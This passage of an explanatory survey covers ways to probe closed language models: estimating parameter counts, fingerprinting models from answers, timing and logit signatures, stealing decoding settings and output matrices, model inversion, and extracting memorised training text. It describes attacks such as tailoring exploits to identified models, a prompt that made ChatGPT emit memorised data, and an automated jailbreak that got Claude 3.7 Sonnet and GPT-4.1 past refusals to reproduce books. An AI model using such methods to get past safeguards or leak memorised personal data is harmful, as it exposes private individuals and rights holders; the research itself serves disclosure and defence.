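The revised version drops the penalty, which makes the hidden step irrelevant, and uses 1,311 of the 1,400 questions. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is now about half its original value. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 fell much further, from 4.0 trillion to 0.7 trillion with reasoning and 0.5 trillion without, while the estimate for GPT-4.1 stayed at 2.2 trillion. Dropping the penalty removes one arbitrary choice, but it also favours models that guess. In Li's comparison, restoring the original penalty to the revised test roughly doubles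 the estimate for Opus 4.7 and nearly halves the one for GPT-4.1.

### What can break the link between memory and size

Refusals distort Li's estimates more than anything else does. Stanford AIMS's *IKP*, an entry for the question set in a database of AI tests, notes that refusals count as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined only 15% and scored 21.5 points higher overall. On the fitted line, those scores correspond to 49 billion parameters for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.1 trillion for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds. Refusals affect Nikolić's test less, because models are less likely to decline to finish a line of Shakespeare, but a strict copyright filter could have the same effect.

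Data selection is harder to rule out. A developer who filters out obscure web pages, or trains mostly on artificial text, will produce a model that scores low for its size. Conversely, several of the GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai scored like models about three times their size. Li's harder tiers also depend heavily on one subject, since 43% of the questions in the top three are about the work of computer scientists.

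Nikolić's choice of famous texts reduces this problem, and the evidence for equal exposure is that the same texts are easy for different models. Across 1,540 pairs of models, the average correlation between their rankings of the 37 texts was 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the four obscure texts, though low agreement on only four texts is weak evidence. A shared ranking also doesn't show equal exposure, because a developer who trained on every classic three times as often as its rivals could get the same ranking with higher accuracy throughout.

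Hidden reasoning can raise scores. Nikolić requires it to be off, so the published method cannot test GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Li allows it and found an average gain of about two points, but some models gained far more. Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 56.1% to 70.7%, which raises its estimated size from about 100 billion to 840 billion parameters. The model has the same weights in both modes, so at least one of these estimates must be badly wrong.

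Retrieval would undermine both methods, because a model that can look up an answer doesn't need to store it. Li argues that the tested models probably weren't looking up answers, since none answered more than about 28% of the questions in the seventh tier.

Deliberate unlearning, or training a model to suppress particular material, would make the model look smaller. Developers may have reasons other than hiding size to suppress some memorised text, since it can expose private information. Nikolić assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the test and makes no claim about providers who are.

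Refusals, filtered data and unlearning lower the estimate, so it remains valid as a lower bound. Retrieval, hidden reasoning and unusually heavy exposure to the test material can raise the estimate above the model's true size, so a lower bound from either method is safe only if the tester can rule out all three.

### Where the two methods disagree

The table compares Nikolić's bounds with the 90% ranges that follow from Li's revised line, in billions of parameters and with reasoning off.

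| Model | Nikolić: at least | Li: 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 | 390–4,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 405 | 15–160 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 | 9–88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 | 330–3,400 |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 | 670–6,900 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 160–1,600 |
| GPT-4o | 111 | 120–1,200 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 | 77–790 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 104 | 76–770 |

Most of the pairs are compatible, but this is a weak test because Nikolić's figures are only minimums and Li's ranges span a factor of ten. The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 clearly conflict, since Nikolić's minimum is more than twice the top of Li's range. Li's figure is less credible because the model frequently refused to answer.

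The methods also give conflicting results on whether Anthropic's small models grew. Between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5, Nikolić's bound rose from 35 to 49 billion parameters, while Li's estimate fell. Nikolić argued that the penalty in Li's first version exaggerated the effect of refusals. The revised version has no penalty, but its estimate still falls, from about 78 to 28 billion.

Open models provide a better comparison because their sizes are known. Li's line gives only 22 billion parameters for Hermes 3 405B and 58 billion for Hermes 4 405B, while Nikolić's held-out predictions for both were within a factor of two. This suggests that continuing famous texts is a better test than answering obscure questions for models whose later training has changed how they respond. However, each Hermes model was used to help predict the other's size.

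Nikolić's minimum of 9 billion parameters for GPT-3.5 Turbo is close to the 7 billion per token that Finlayson and colleagues guessed from the model's width. Li's range fits that guess only if the model is a mixture of experts whose total parameter count is at least ten times the number it uses per token.

A confirmed size for a closed model would be a better check. Li's results list GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, but OpenAI left the size out of its technical report, so that figure is unconfirmed. The revised line gives about 620 billion for GPT-4, with a range from 190 billion to 2.0 trillion.

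### Estimates from price and speed

An older approach starts from how fast a model produces output. For each token, the provider's processors must read every parameter the model uses from memory, so the output speed limits how many parameters the model can use per token. If a group of processors can read 24 trillion bytes a second and a customer receives 100 tokens a second, the processors can read at most 240 billion bytes per token. The model can then use at most 240 billion parameters per token if each takes one byte, or 480 billion if the provider has compressed them to half a byte each.

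Prices add a second limit on the parameter count, provided that the company isn't selling at a loss. As an example of this approach, Nikolić cites a 2024 essay by the research group Epoch AI, which argued that frontier language models had "become much smaller".

The calculation depends on facts that providers rarely disclose, such as the type and number of processors, the compression of the weights and the profit margin. It also fails if the provider uses a small model to draft several tokens and a large one to check them all at once, because the large model then reads its weights less than once per token. Li argues that these unknowns can put the estimates off by more than a factor of two, but acknowledges that estimates based on obscure questions are similarly uncertain.

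Price and speed mainly reflect the parameters active for each token, while how much a model remembers seems to depend more on the total. Among the mixture-of-experts models in Li's calibration set, total size accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active size for 41%. Sturb and LawrenceC caution that this gap is partly an artefact, because the models' active sizes were too similar to explain much. In the first version, predictions from total size were typically off by a factor of 1.49 and those from active size by 1.69, which is not a large difference.

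Combining the two approaches could still rule out some designs that neither excludes alone, because speed gives an upper bound on the active parameters and memorised text gives a lower bound on the total. Li proposes this but has not done it. Any such estimate would also need new measurements, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released successors to the tested models, and a size inferred for GPT-5.5 is not reliable evidence of GPT-6's size.

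## Recognising a model from its outputs

It is easier to tell which of several known models produced an answer than to measure an unknown model, because the tester can collect outputs from each candidate in advance and look for the closest match. Attackers want to identify the model behind a chatbot because many attacks work better when designed for a particular model, while customers want to check that they are getting the model they paid for.

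### Identifying a model by its answers

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found this unreliable. Only one of the models tested, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version. Several open models answered that they were ChatGPT or GPT-3, usually because their developers had trained them on text from OpenAI's models. A company can also instruct its chatbot to give a false name.

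A wrong answer can still identify a model if the model gives it consistently. When asked which model it is, for example, Phi-3-mini answers that it is GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answers that it is Phi. Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions that different models answer differently but that each model answers in much the same way regardless of the operator's instructions. Ethical questions, sentences that mix languages and requests that models refuse were all useful. Refusals help because their wording varies between models. The researchers chose eight questions from about 50 candidates.

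A small neural network was trained to recognise 42 models from their answers, with each model run under 75 combinations of instructions and settings. On new combinations, it identified the right model 95.3% of the time from eight answers and 90% of the time from three. It did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mainly because it confused that model with close relatives such as Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it.

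New models appear too often for a fixed list of 42 to stay useful. In a second version, the network converts the eight answers into a vector and compares it with a database of vectors, so a tester can add a model without retraining. When the researchers left a model out of training and then added its vector to the database, they recognised it 81.2% of the time on average. They ran all these tests on applications they had simulated. Accuracy could be lower on commercial products that filter or rewrite a model's answers.

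Knowing which model a chatbot runs on may help an attacker more than knowing the model's width or parameter count. An attacker who identifies an open model can download it and design attacks with full access to its weights. If the model is closed, the attacker can practise on the developer's API, where the chatbot's operator will not see the attempts.

An operator can try to detect questions meant to identify the model and replace its answers to them. Pasquini and colleagues more than halved the accuracy of their own attack by doing this for two types of question, but an attacker who switched to other types did about as well as before. Even ordinary questions from a public dataset worked, though the attacker needed more of them. Replacing the answers to all such questions would make the chatbot much less useful.

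### Checking what a provider serves

Many companies sell access to the same open models. A provider can save money by quantising a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision, and may not tell customers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for such changes. The customer sends the same prompts to the provider and to a reference copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

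The test counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. Apart from a scaling factor, the difference between the two sets is

D = (average matches within the reference set) + (average matches within the provider's set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

Suppose the reference copy answers "cat" and "car", and the provider's model answers "dog" and "dot". Each pair has two matching characters. Of the four comparisons between the sets, only "cat" and "dot" have a match, and they have just one, so the average is 0.25 and D = 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 3.5. If both sets came from the same model, D would be close to zero on average. To test whether a value of D is too large to be chance, the customer can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and count how often D is at least as large.

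In simulations with ten answers to each of 25 prompts and a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantised and watermarked models. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected every substitution of one model for another, except within the Llama family, where it detected some substitutions only about three-quarters of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models, sold by nine companies in summer 2024. Eleven did not match Meta's published weights at either 16-bit or 32-bit precision: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. The researchers had set the false alarm rate at 1%, so they would expect less than one false alarm among the 31 endpoints. Each test cost under a dollar. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI,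 which passed, but they did not share the work with any provider before publication.

A mismatch doesn't reveal its cause, which could be quantisation, a watermark or a faulty temperature setting. It also doesn't show that the answers are worse. On a coding test, D explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between endpoints. Some differences were large, though. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because the test misses some changes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites later work in which statistical tests on text failed to detect quantisation about half the time.

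Customers of a closed model have no reference copy, so they can only compare its answers with earlier ones from the same API. Li also proposes comparing two models' wrong answers to obscure questions. A question has one right answer but many possible wrong ones, so independently trained models should seldom make the same mistake. Li reports that frequent shared mistakes can distinguish an updated model from one trained from scratch.

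### Inferring the decoding settings

Companies that build products on someone else's model choose the decoding settings, such as temperature, that control how the product selects each token. These settings affect the quality of the text and can be expensive to test. In *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023) give an example in which having 20 people rate 100 paragraphs from each of nine configurations costs $63,000. They show that a competitor could infer the chosen settings for a few dollars.

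The competitor needs to know the model's original probabilities for at least two tokens, which may be available from the API or from a public copy of the model. They then send one prompt to the product many times and count the tokens it returns. If p₁ and p₂ are the original probabilities of two tokens and q₁ and q₂ are their observed frequencies, the temperature is

τ = ln(p₁/p₂) / ln(q₁/q₂)

For instance, suppose the original probabilities of the two most likely tokens are 67% and 24%, and the product returns them 51% and 31% of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens is about 1.0 for the original probabilities and 0.5 for the product's outputs, so the temperature is about 2.

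Some products choose only among the k most likely tokens. After enough repetitions, the number of distinct tokens stops growing at k. Others use nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 90% and the original probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, the product keeps the first two tokens, which total 91%. The first token then appears 67/91, or about 74%, of the time. Dividing 67% by 74% gives 0.91, close to the true threshold.

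Naseh and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo, using decoding settings they had added themselves. The attack cost $0.80, $1, $4 and $40 on the four versions of GPT-3. They did not attack a real product, whose hidden instructions could change the original probabilities and make the estimates less accurate.

### The rhythm of token arrival

Someone who can't read a model's answers may still be able to identify the model from their timing. Many services send each token as soon as the model produces it, and the gaps between tokens depend on the model and the hardware. *LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) measured these gaps for 16 open models with one to nine billion parameters, all running on the same graphics processor. The table shows the mean gap and standard deviation for four of them, in milliseconds. The network columns measure gaps between data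 packets, which may contain several tokens.

| Model | Same machine | Local network | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.9 ± 0.4 | 3.2 ± 5.7 | 57 ± 101 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0 ± 0.6 | 7.3 ± 6.0 | 124 ± 184 |
| Granite 3 MoE 3B | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 7.5 ± 5.4 | 131 ± 201 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 ± 0.7 | 10.3 ± 6.9 | 176 ± 306 |

Larger models were generally slower, but Granite 3 MoE 3B had almost the same average timing gap as Llama 3 8B, which has more than twice as many parameters. Timing can therefore help identify a model, but it doesn't reliably indicate the model's size. Granite's gaps also varied much less than Llama's on the same machine, so the spread of the gaps is another clue to which model is running.

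The internet connection, from a server in Qatar to a client in Sweden, made the gaps much more variable. Even in stable conditions, distinguishing Granite from Llama 3 8B by the average gap alone would take thousands of packets. Alhazbi and colleagues instead trained a neural network on 36 features of packet size and timing, calculated over half-second windows.

Alhazbi and colleagues also tested the approach on ten closed models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. In the published version of their paper, they report an F1 score of 85% on traffic from another day, 74% on other networks and 71% through a VPN. The F1 score combines the share of identifications that were correct with the share of each model's traffic that was recognised.

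In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets from 60,000 conversations to tell ten open models apart with 97.7% accuracy. They ran the models on their own server and assumed that the eavesdropper had example traffic from every candidate. On a commercial service, other customers' requests would also affect the timing. Moving a model to faster processors would change the timing too, so a customer could easily mistake new hardware for a new model.

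### The ellipse signature

A model's output probabilities can also identify it. In 2024, researchers measured a model's width, d, using the fact that its logits fit into a space with only d dimensions. That space can also identify the model, but anyone who recovers it can produce fake outputs that fit. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues showed that the logits also lie on an ellipse within that space, a constraint that is much harder to fake.

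The ellipse arises because normalisation puts the hidden vectors close to a sphere, which the output matrix then stretches and rotates. Many models also scale and shift the vectors after normalising them, which changes the ellipse's shape and position.

In two dimensions, suppose the normalised vector is (a, b), with a² + b² = 1, and the output matrix doubles the first entry. The logits (z₁, z₂) are then (2a, b), so every genuine output satisfies (z₁/2)² + z₂² = 1. The output (1.2, 0.8) passes because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, while (1.2, 0.6) fails because 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. For a real model, the tester reverses the output matrix's stretching and checks whether the result has the right length.

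Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. They first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' d-dimensional spaces, as a forger would. Each model's own outputs were still several orders of magnitude closer to its ellipse than any other model's outputs were. They could even distinguish the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before it. The tester needs the final layer's parameters and the probabilities from a single step, but not the prompt or the rest of the model.

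To forge the signature by any known method, an attacker has to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. In two dimensions, five points are enough, but the number grows roughly as d²/2. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost of collecting the outputs at September 2025 prices:

| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper limit) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
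| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The attacker must then fit the ellipse, which takes time proportional to d⁶, where d is the number of dimensions. Finlayson and colleagues timed this for up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors. A model with a width of 8,192 has 32 times as many dimensions, so fitting its ellipse would take about a billion times as much work. Extrapolating from their timings, they estimate that a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years.

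This is still polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the width. Cryptographers want the work to grow much faster, so that a slightly longer key defeats a much faster computer. The researchers also could not rule out a faster way to forge outputs. They therefore call the signature "forgery-resistant" instead of unforgeable.

They suggest that a provider could give its ellipse to a trusted third party, who could help settle disputes over whether the provider's model had produced a harmful answer. But each signature covers only one token's probabilities, so someone could assemble a false answer from genuine outputs to different prompts. The third party would need another way to detect that.

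### The ranking signature

Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that the order in which a model ranks possible next tokens can identify the model, even without the tokens' probabilities. This works because a model's output matrix makes most rankings impossible.

The earlier toy model has four tokens and a width of 2, and its output matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). For a hidden vector (a, b), the first token's logit is a, the third's is a + b and the fourth's is a − b. The first is always the average of the third and fourth, so it never ranks above both or below both. Only 8 of the 24 orderings of the four tokens can therefore occur.

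The share of token orders that a model can produce shrinks quickly as models grow. A random matrix with seven rows and three columns can produce 352 of the 5,040 orders of seven tokens, or 7%. A matrix with 32,000 rows and 400 columns can produce about 10²⁶⁰⁸ of the more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰⁰ orders of 32,000 tokens. A second model is therefore extremely unlikely to be able to produce a ranking taken from the first.

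Finlayson and colleagues took 100 full token rankings from Pythia-70M, a small open model with a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. They then trained the model for one more step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. The changed model could not have produced any of the 100 rankings.

A ranking of only the most likely tokens can also identify a model if it is long enough. For a sister model trained on slightly different data, half of the rankings became impossible to produce by the 370th token. An untrained random matrix failed before the 100th token. In a single test on larger models, a ranking from Olmo 3 8B became impossible for its fine-tuned version to produce at the 2,481st token.

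To forge this signature, an attacker would have to find a matrix that allows the same rankings. The researchers prove that this is computationally hard in the worst case. For a model of width 2, each token is a point on a plane, and the ranking is the order of the points along some direction. As the direction turns through 180 degrees, pairs of neighbouring tokens swap places until the order has reversed. But even with five tokens, no arrangement of points can produce some sequences of swaps. Deciding whether a sequence is possible is at least as hard as every problem in NP, a class that includes many problems with no known efficient solution. A fast way to fit a matrix to any set of rankings would also solve this problem quickly.

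"Unforgeable" is still too strong a word, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy in most others. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how hard the typical case is. They used gradient descent, a standard training method, to try to fit a matrix of 128 tokens and width 64 to a set of rankings, and generally failed with more than 50 rankings. With 48, three of five attempts succeeded, but the fitted matrices could not produce any of 2,000 new rankings from the original. This is good evidence against one obvious method of forgery. The proof covers forging a matrix, and they leave open whether forging a single ranking is easier.

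### Stealing the output matrix from rankings

The same paper shows that an API can leak its model's output matrix through full rankings alone. If two tokens' logits tend to rise and fall together, so do their positions in the rankings. An attacker who collects enough rankings can estimate these correlations, which depend on the output matrix.

The calculation is almost the same as in the 2024 attack on logits. The attacker replaces each logit with the token's position and subtracts the average position. The singular values then reveal the width d, and the first d directions approximate the space spanned by the matrix's columns. The proof assumes that the hidden vectors follow a normal distribution and that all tokens' logits vary equally. In Pythia-70M, the first assumption was only roughly true, while the second held for most tokens.

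Finlayson and colleagues tested the attack on Pythia-70M with both simulated hidden vectors and vectors from real text. They recovered one matrix from 65,536 simulated rankings. The error fell as they added rankings, but so slowly that a nearly exact copy might require an exponential number. With full rankings, the recovered matrix was closer to the original than the sister model's matrix was. It was still too inaccurate to forge the signature, since it could no longer produce genuine rankings after 360 to 390 tokens.

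A provider could avoid most of the leak by limiting the length of its rankings. For Pythia-70M, rankings of more than about 370 tokens could rule out the sister model, but the stolen matrix was closer to the real one than the sister's was only when rankings exceeded about 16,000 tokens. The researchers suggest a limit equal to the model's width, which would reveal the width but protect the matrix. In their test on Olmo 3 8B, the stolen matrix was also less accurate than a related model's when rankings were limited to 4,096 tokens.

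The attack weakens one of the defences proposed in 2024, replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens. A customer can ban the most likely token, see which one replaces it, and repeat until they have the full ranking. For Pythia-70M's vocabulary, this would take about 50,000 calls per ranking, or over three billion for 65,536 rankings. A limit of 300 banned tokens would stop each ranking at the 301st token.

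### Checking allegedly leaked weights

Suppose someone publishes what they say are the weights of a private model, and the model's API returns rankings. An investigator can request a handful of rankings and use linear programming to check whether any hidden vector would produce each one with the published output matrix. For Olmo 3 8B, each check took two to three minutes.

If the file contained the toy matrix above and the API ranked the tokens third, first, second, fourth, the file would pass, because the hidden vector (2, 1.1) gives logits of 2, 1.1, 3.1 and 0.9, which put the tokens in that order. If the API ever ranked the first token above both the third and the fourth, the file would fail, because no hidden vector can produce that ranking.

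If the test fails, the file does not contain the exact output matrix now in use. The leak could still be genuine, since the provider may have trained the model further or lowered the precision of its weights after someone copied them. Finlayson and colleagues found that either change alters the signature completely.

If several new rankings pass, the publisher almost certainly had access to the real output matrix. An approximate copy stolen through the API would probably fail, because the copies of ada and babbage that researchers extracted in 2024 had typical errors of 0.0005 to 0.0007 per weight, several times the largest change in the one-step Pythia test. But the check covers only the output matrix, so a file with the real matrix and invented weights everywhere else would also pass. To rule that out, the investigator would have to run the whole model and compare its answers with the API's.

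Few investigators could use this check today. Many APIs return no ranked tokens, and the rest usually stop at 20, which is far too few to distinguish related models. Commercial services also spread a model over many machines whose calculations differ slightly, so two nearly tied tokens could swap places, and a full ranking might then fail to match even the correct weights.

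## Reconstructing training data from a model's outputs

Model inversion can affect the people whose data a company used to train its model, while identifying a model or measuring its size mainly affects the company. The term comes from *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), a study of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose depends partly on a patient's genes. The study showed that someone with a dosing model and a few facts about a patient could infer the patient's genetic markers.

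### Working backwards from a dose

The model was a linear regression that suggested a starting dose from a patient's demographic details, medical history and genetic markers. The attacker knows the patient's dose and everything else about the patient except one marker. They try each possible value of the marker, run the model, and score the value by how well the prediction fits the real dose and how common the value is:

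score(v) = P(real dose, given the model's prediction for v) × P(v)

The value with the highest score best explains the dose, given what the attacker already knows.

Suppose the marker is a gene variant that 30% of people carry. For a patient of this age and weight, the model predicts 35 mg a week without the variant and 25 mg with it, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 mg. The patient takes 25 mg.

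| | No variant | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted dose | 35 mg | 25 mg |
| Fit to the real dose, exp(−difference²/50) | 0.135 | 1 |
| Share of the population | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Score | 0.095 | 0.30 |

The probability that the patient carries the variant is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.095), or about 76%, up from 30% before the attacker used the model. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) reports that the attack in the real study predicted a marker almost as accurately as a linear model trained on the original patient data to predict it.

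### Faces from confidence scores

Trying every value is infeasible when the unknown is a photograph. The images in the 2015 study had about 10,000 pixels, each of which could take any brightness, so Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart searched for the image step by step. The attacker starts with a blank image and the name of someone a face recogniser can identify. They read the recogniser's confidence that the image shows that person, adjust all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the confidence, and repeat until it stops rising.

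The researchers trained three face recognisers on photographs of 40 people, then asked online workers to use each reconstructed face to pick the right person out of a line-up. For the simplest recogniser, the workers chose correctly more than 80% of the time, and the most skilled workers almost 95% of the time. They did worse with the two networks that had hidden layers, but still far better than guessing. Rounding the recognisers' confidence scores greatly weakened the attack, though the researchers did not test whether an attacker could adapt.

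This search finds only a typical image of a class, which was revealing here because each class contained photographs of only one person. The same search on a model that sorts photographs into "smiling" and "not smiling" would be more likely to produce a generic smile. *The Secret Revealer* reports that early attempts to invert even simple neural networks were unconvincing, and that a later method had a high success rate on deep ones.

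### A person's record or a pattern in the population

The warfarin example also shows the main objection to calling such attacks a privacy breach. The calculation would give the same 76% for a patient who was not in the training data, because the model has learned that carriers need less warfarin, which is what a dosing model is supposed to learn. Jayaraman and Evans (2022) note in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* that researchers often regard this kind of inference as science and therefore see no privacy risk in it.

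Jayaraman and Evans cite the computer scientist Graham Cormode, who replies that a person's privacy is at risk if a model helps someone infer a private fact about them more accurately, whether or not their record was in the training data. Jayaraman and Evans add that the objection assumes the attacker already knows the pattern. A hospital or an insurer may hold data containing patterns that no outsider knows, and a model trained on that data can reveal them.

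Two comparisons show what an attack has recovered. The first is with imputation, the standard statistical practice of guessing a missing value from the known ones, which requires no access to the model. If the attack does no better than imputation, the attacker has learned nothing from the model. The second compares the attack's accuracy on people in the training data with its accuracy on similar people outside it. Equal accuracy means the attack has found a population pattern, while higher accuracy on people in the training data means the model is leaking something about their individual records.

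Jayaraman and Evans compared imputation with attacks on a model trained on 50,000 hospital records from Texas. The attacker knew the patients' other details and tried to pick 100 who were Hispanic. About 28% of all patients were Hispanic. The table shows the share of correct picks, which depended on how many similar records the attacker already had.

| Attacker's method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
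|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Querying the model | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Inspecting the model's internals | 64% | 51% | 50% |

Querying the model added nothing for an attacker who already had 5,000 records. When the attacker had only 50, imputing from those records alone was no better than picking at random, but with access to the model's internals, half the picks were correct. These attacks worked about as well on patients outside the training data, so Jayaraman and Evans conclude that the model mostly revealed patterns in the population.

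Some inversion attacks recover individual records. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart tested one on a public decision tree trained on a survey about how Americans like their steak. The survey also asked respondents whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The published tree included the number of respondents who had followed each branch. Using those counts, the attack identified 21% of the people who had admitted cheating, with no false positives. When the researchers trained trees on half of the data, the attack's precision was up to 70 percentage points higher for people in that half than for the others. On a larger survey of about 16,000 people, an attack on a similar question again produced no false positives but identified only 0.7% of those who had answered yes.

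Membership inference tests for this kind of leak directly. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) describes training a second model to recognise how a target model's predictions differ between its training data and other records. The researchers tested the attack on models built with commercial services, including Google's.

A model can leak particular records even if it looks safe on average. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered hundreds of training passages word for word from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Yet GPT-2's average prediction error was only about 10% lower on its training text than on other text, so a simple error threshold would be little help in determining whether a typical passage was in the training data.

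### Memorised text in GPT-2 and ChatGPT

When a model produces text, an attacker may be able to get it to output passages from its training data, without working backwards from a score. This is called extraction. Carlini and colleagues consider it more dangerous than the older form of inversion because it can yield an exact phone number or password instead of a likeness.

It is hard to tell memorised passages from invented ones. Carlini and colleagues generated a large collection of texts with GPT-2, then looked for those it predicted more easily than expected, judging by comparisons such as smaller versions of GPT-2 and the compression program zlib. GPT-2 can easily predict a phrase repeated over and over, but zlib can also compress it well, so the prediction is little evidence of memorisation. A long random identifier barely compresses, so if GPT-2 predicts one easily, it was probably in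 the training data.

Researchers picked 1,800 candidate passages from GPT-2's output, and the model's developers checked them against the training data, confirming 604 as memorised. With the best combination of methods, 67% of the candidates were memorised. Excluding news stories, 46 of the memorised passages named individuals, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. The researchers could extend one passage of computer code to 1,450 lines.

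In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found an unusual type of prompt that made gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, abandon its conversational style and output memorised text about 150 times as often. Without that prompt, only 0.02% of the tokens they got from the chatbot belonged to long passages copied from the web, which made it seem much safer than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a presumably similar model that was not trained to chat, for which the figure was 0.85%. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

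OpenAI's training data is secret, so the researchers compared the outputs with nine terabytes of public web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They chose 50 because news articles written after the comparison data was collected never matched it for more than 25 tokens, apart from quotations, and they doubled that length to be safe. This method probably undercounted the memorised text. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150, compared with 70 in their own collection.

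The attack did not work on any other commercial model the researchers tested. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. The attack still matters because it showed that training the model to chat had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

### Whole books from the models of 2025

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening sentence or two of a book and no other text from it, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers used an automated method to get past their safeguards.

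The results include only passages of at least 100 words that were nearly identical to the book and in the right order, to avoid counting coincidences. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and the cost of the repeated requests to continue.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
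| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These figures don't rank the models by how much they have memorised, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% reflects its safeguards more than its memorisation.

*Harry Potter* was also an unusually easy target. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised, but most of their attempts on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of three other books (*1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*). Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced was about 3,700 words.

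As a check, the researchers also tested the models on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models could continue even its opening, so it is very unlikely that they produced the other books' text without having memorized it.

The researchers notified the four companies in September 2025. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems. The results are strong evidence about that generation of models, but the companies' newer models may have different training data and safeguards.

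### A disputed result from fine-tuned models

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can also make a model reproduce books it has memorised. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave the models summaries of books not used in the fine-tuning. By the researchers' measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to make them reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

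That measure counts a word of the book as covered if it appeared in a run of at least five matching words in any of the model's 100 attempts at each excerpt. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this makes the headline figure invalid. Cooper, who also worked on the study of whole books, points out that researchers normally require about 37 matching words. A model can easily write "two cups on the table" without having memorised it, especially when the summary in the prompt mentions the cups and the table. Cooper also objects that the study did not apply the measure to books published after the models' training. In one of the study's own comparisons, GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning only on synthetic stories, which the researchers had described as almost no extraction.

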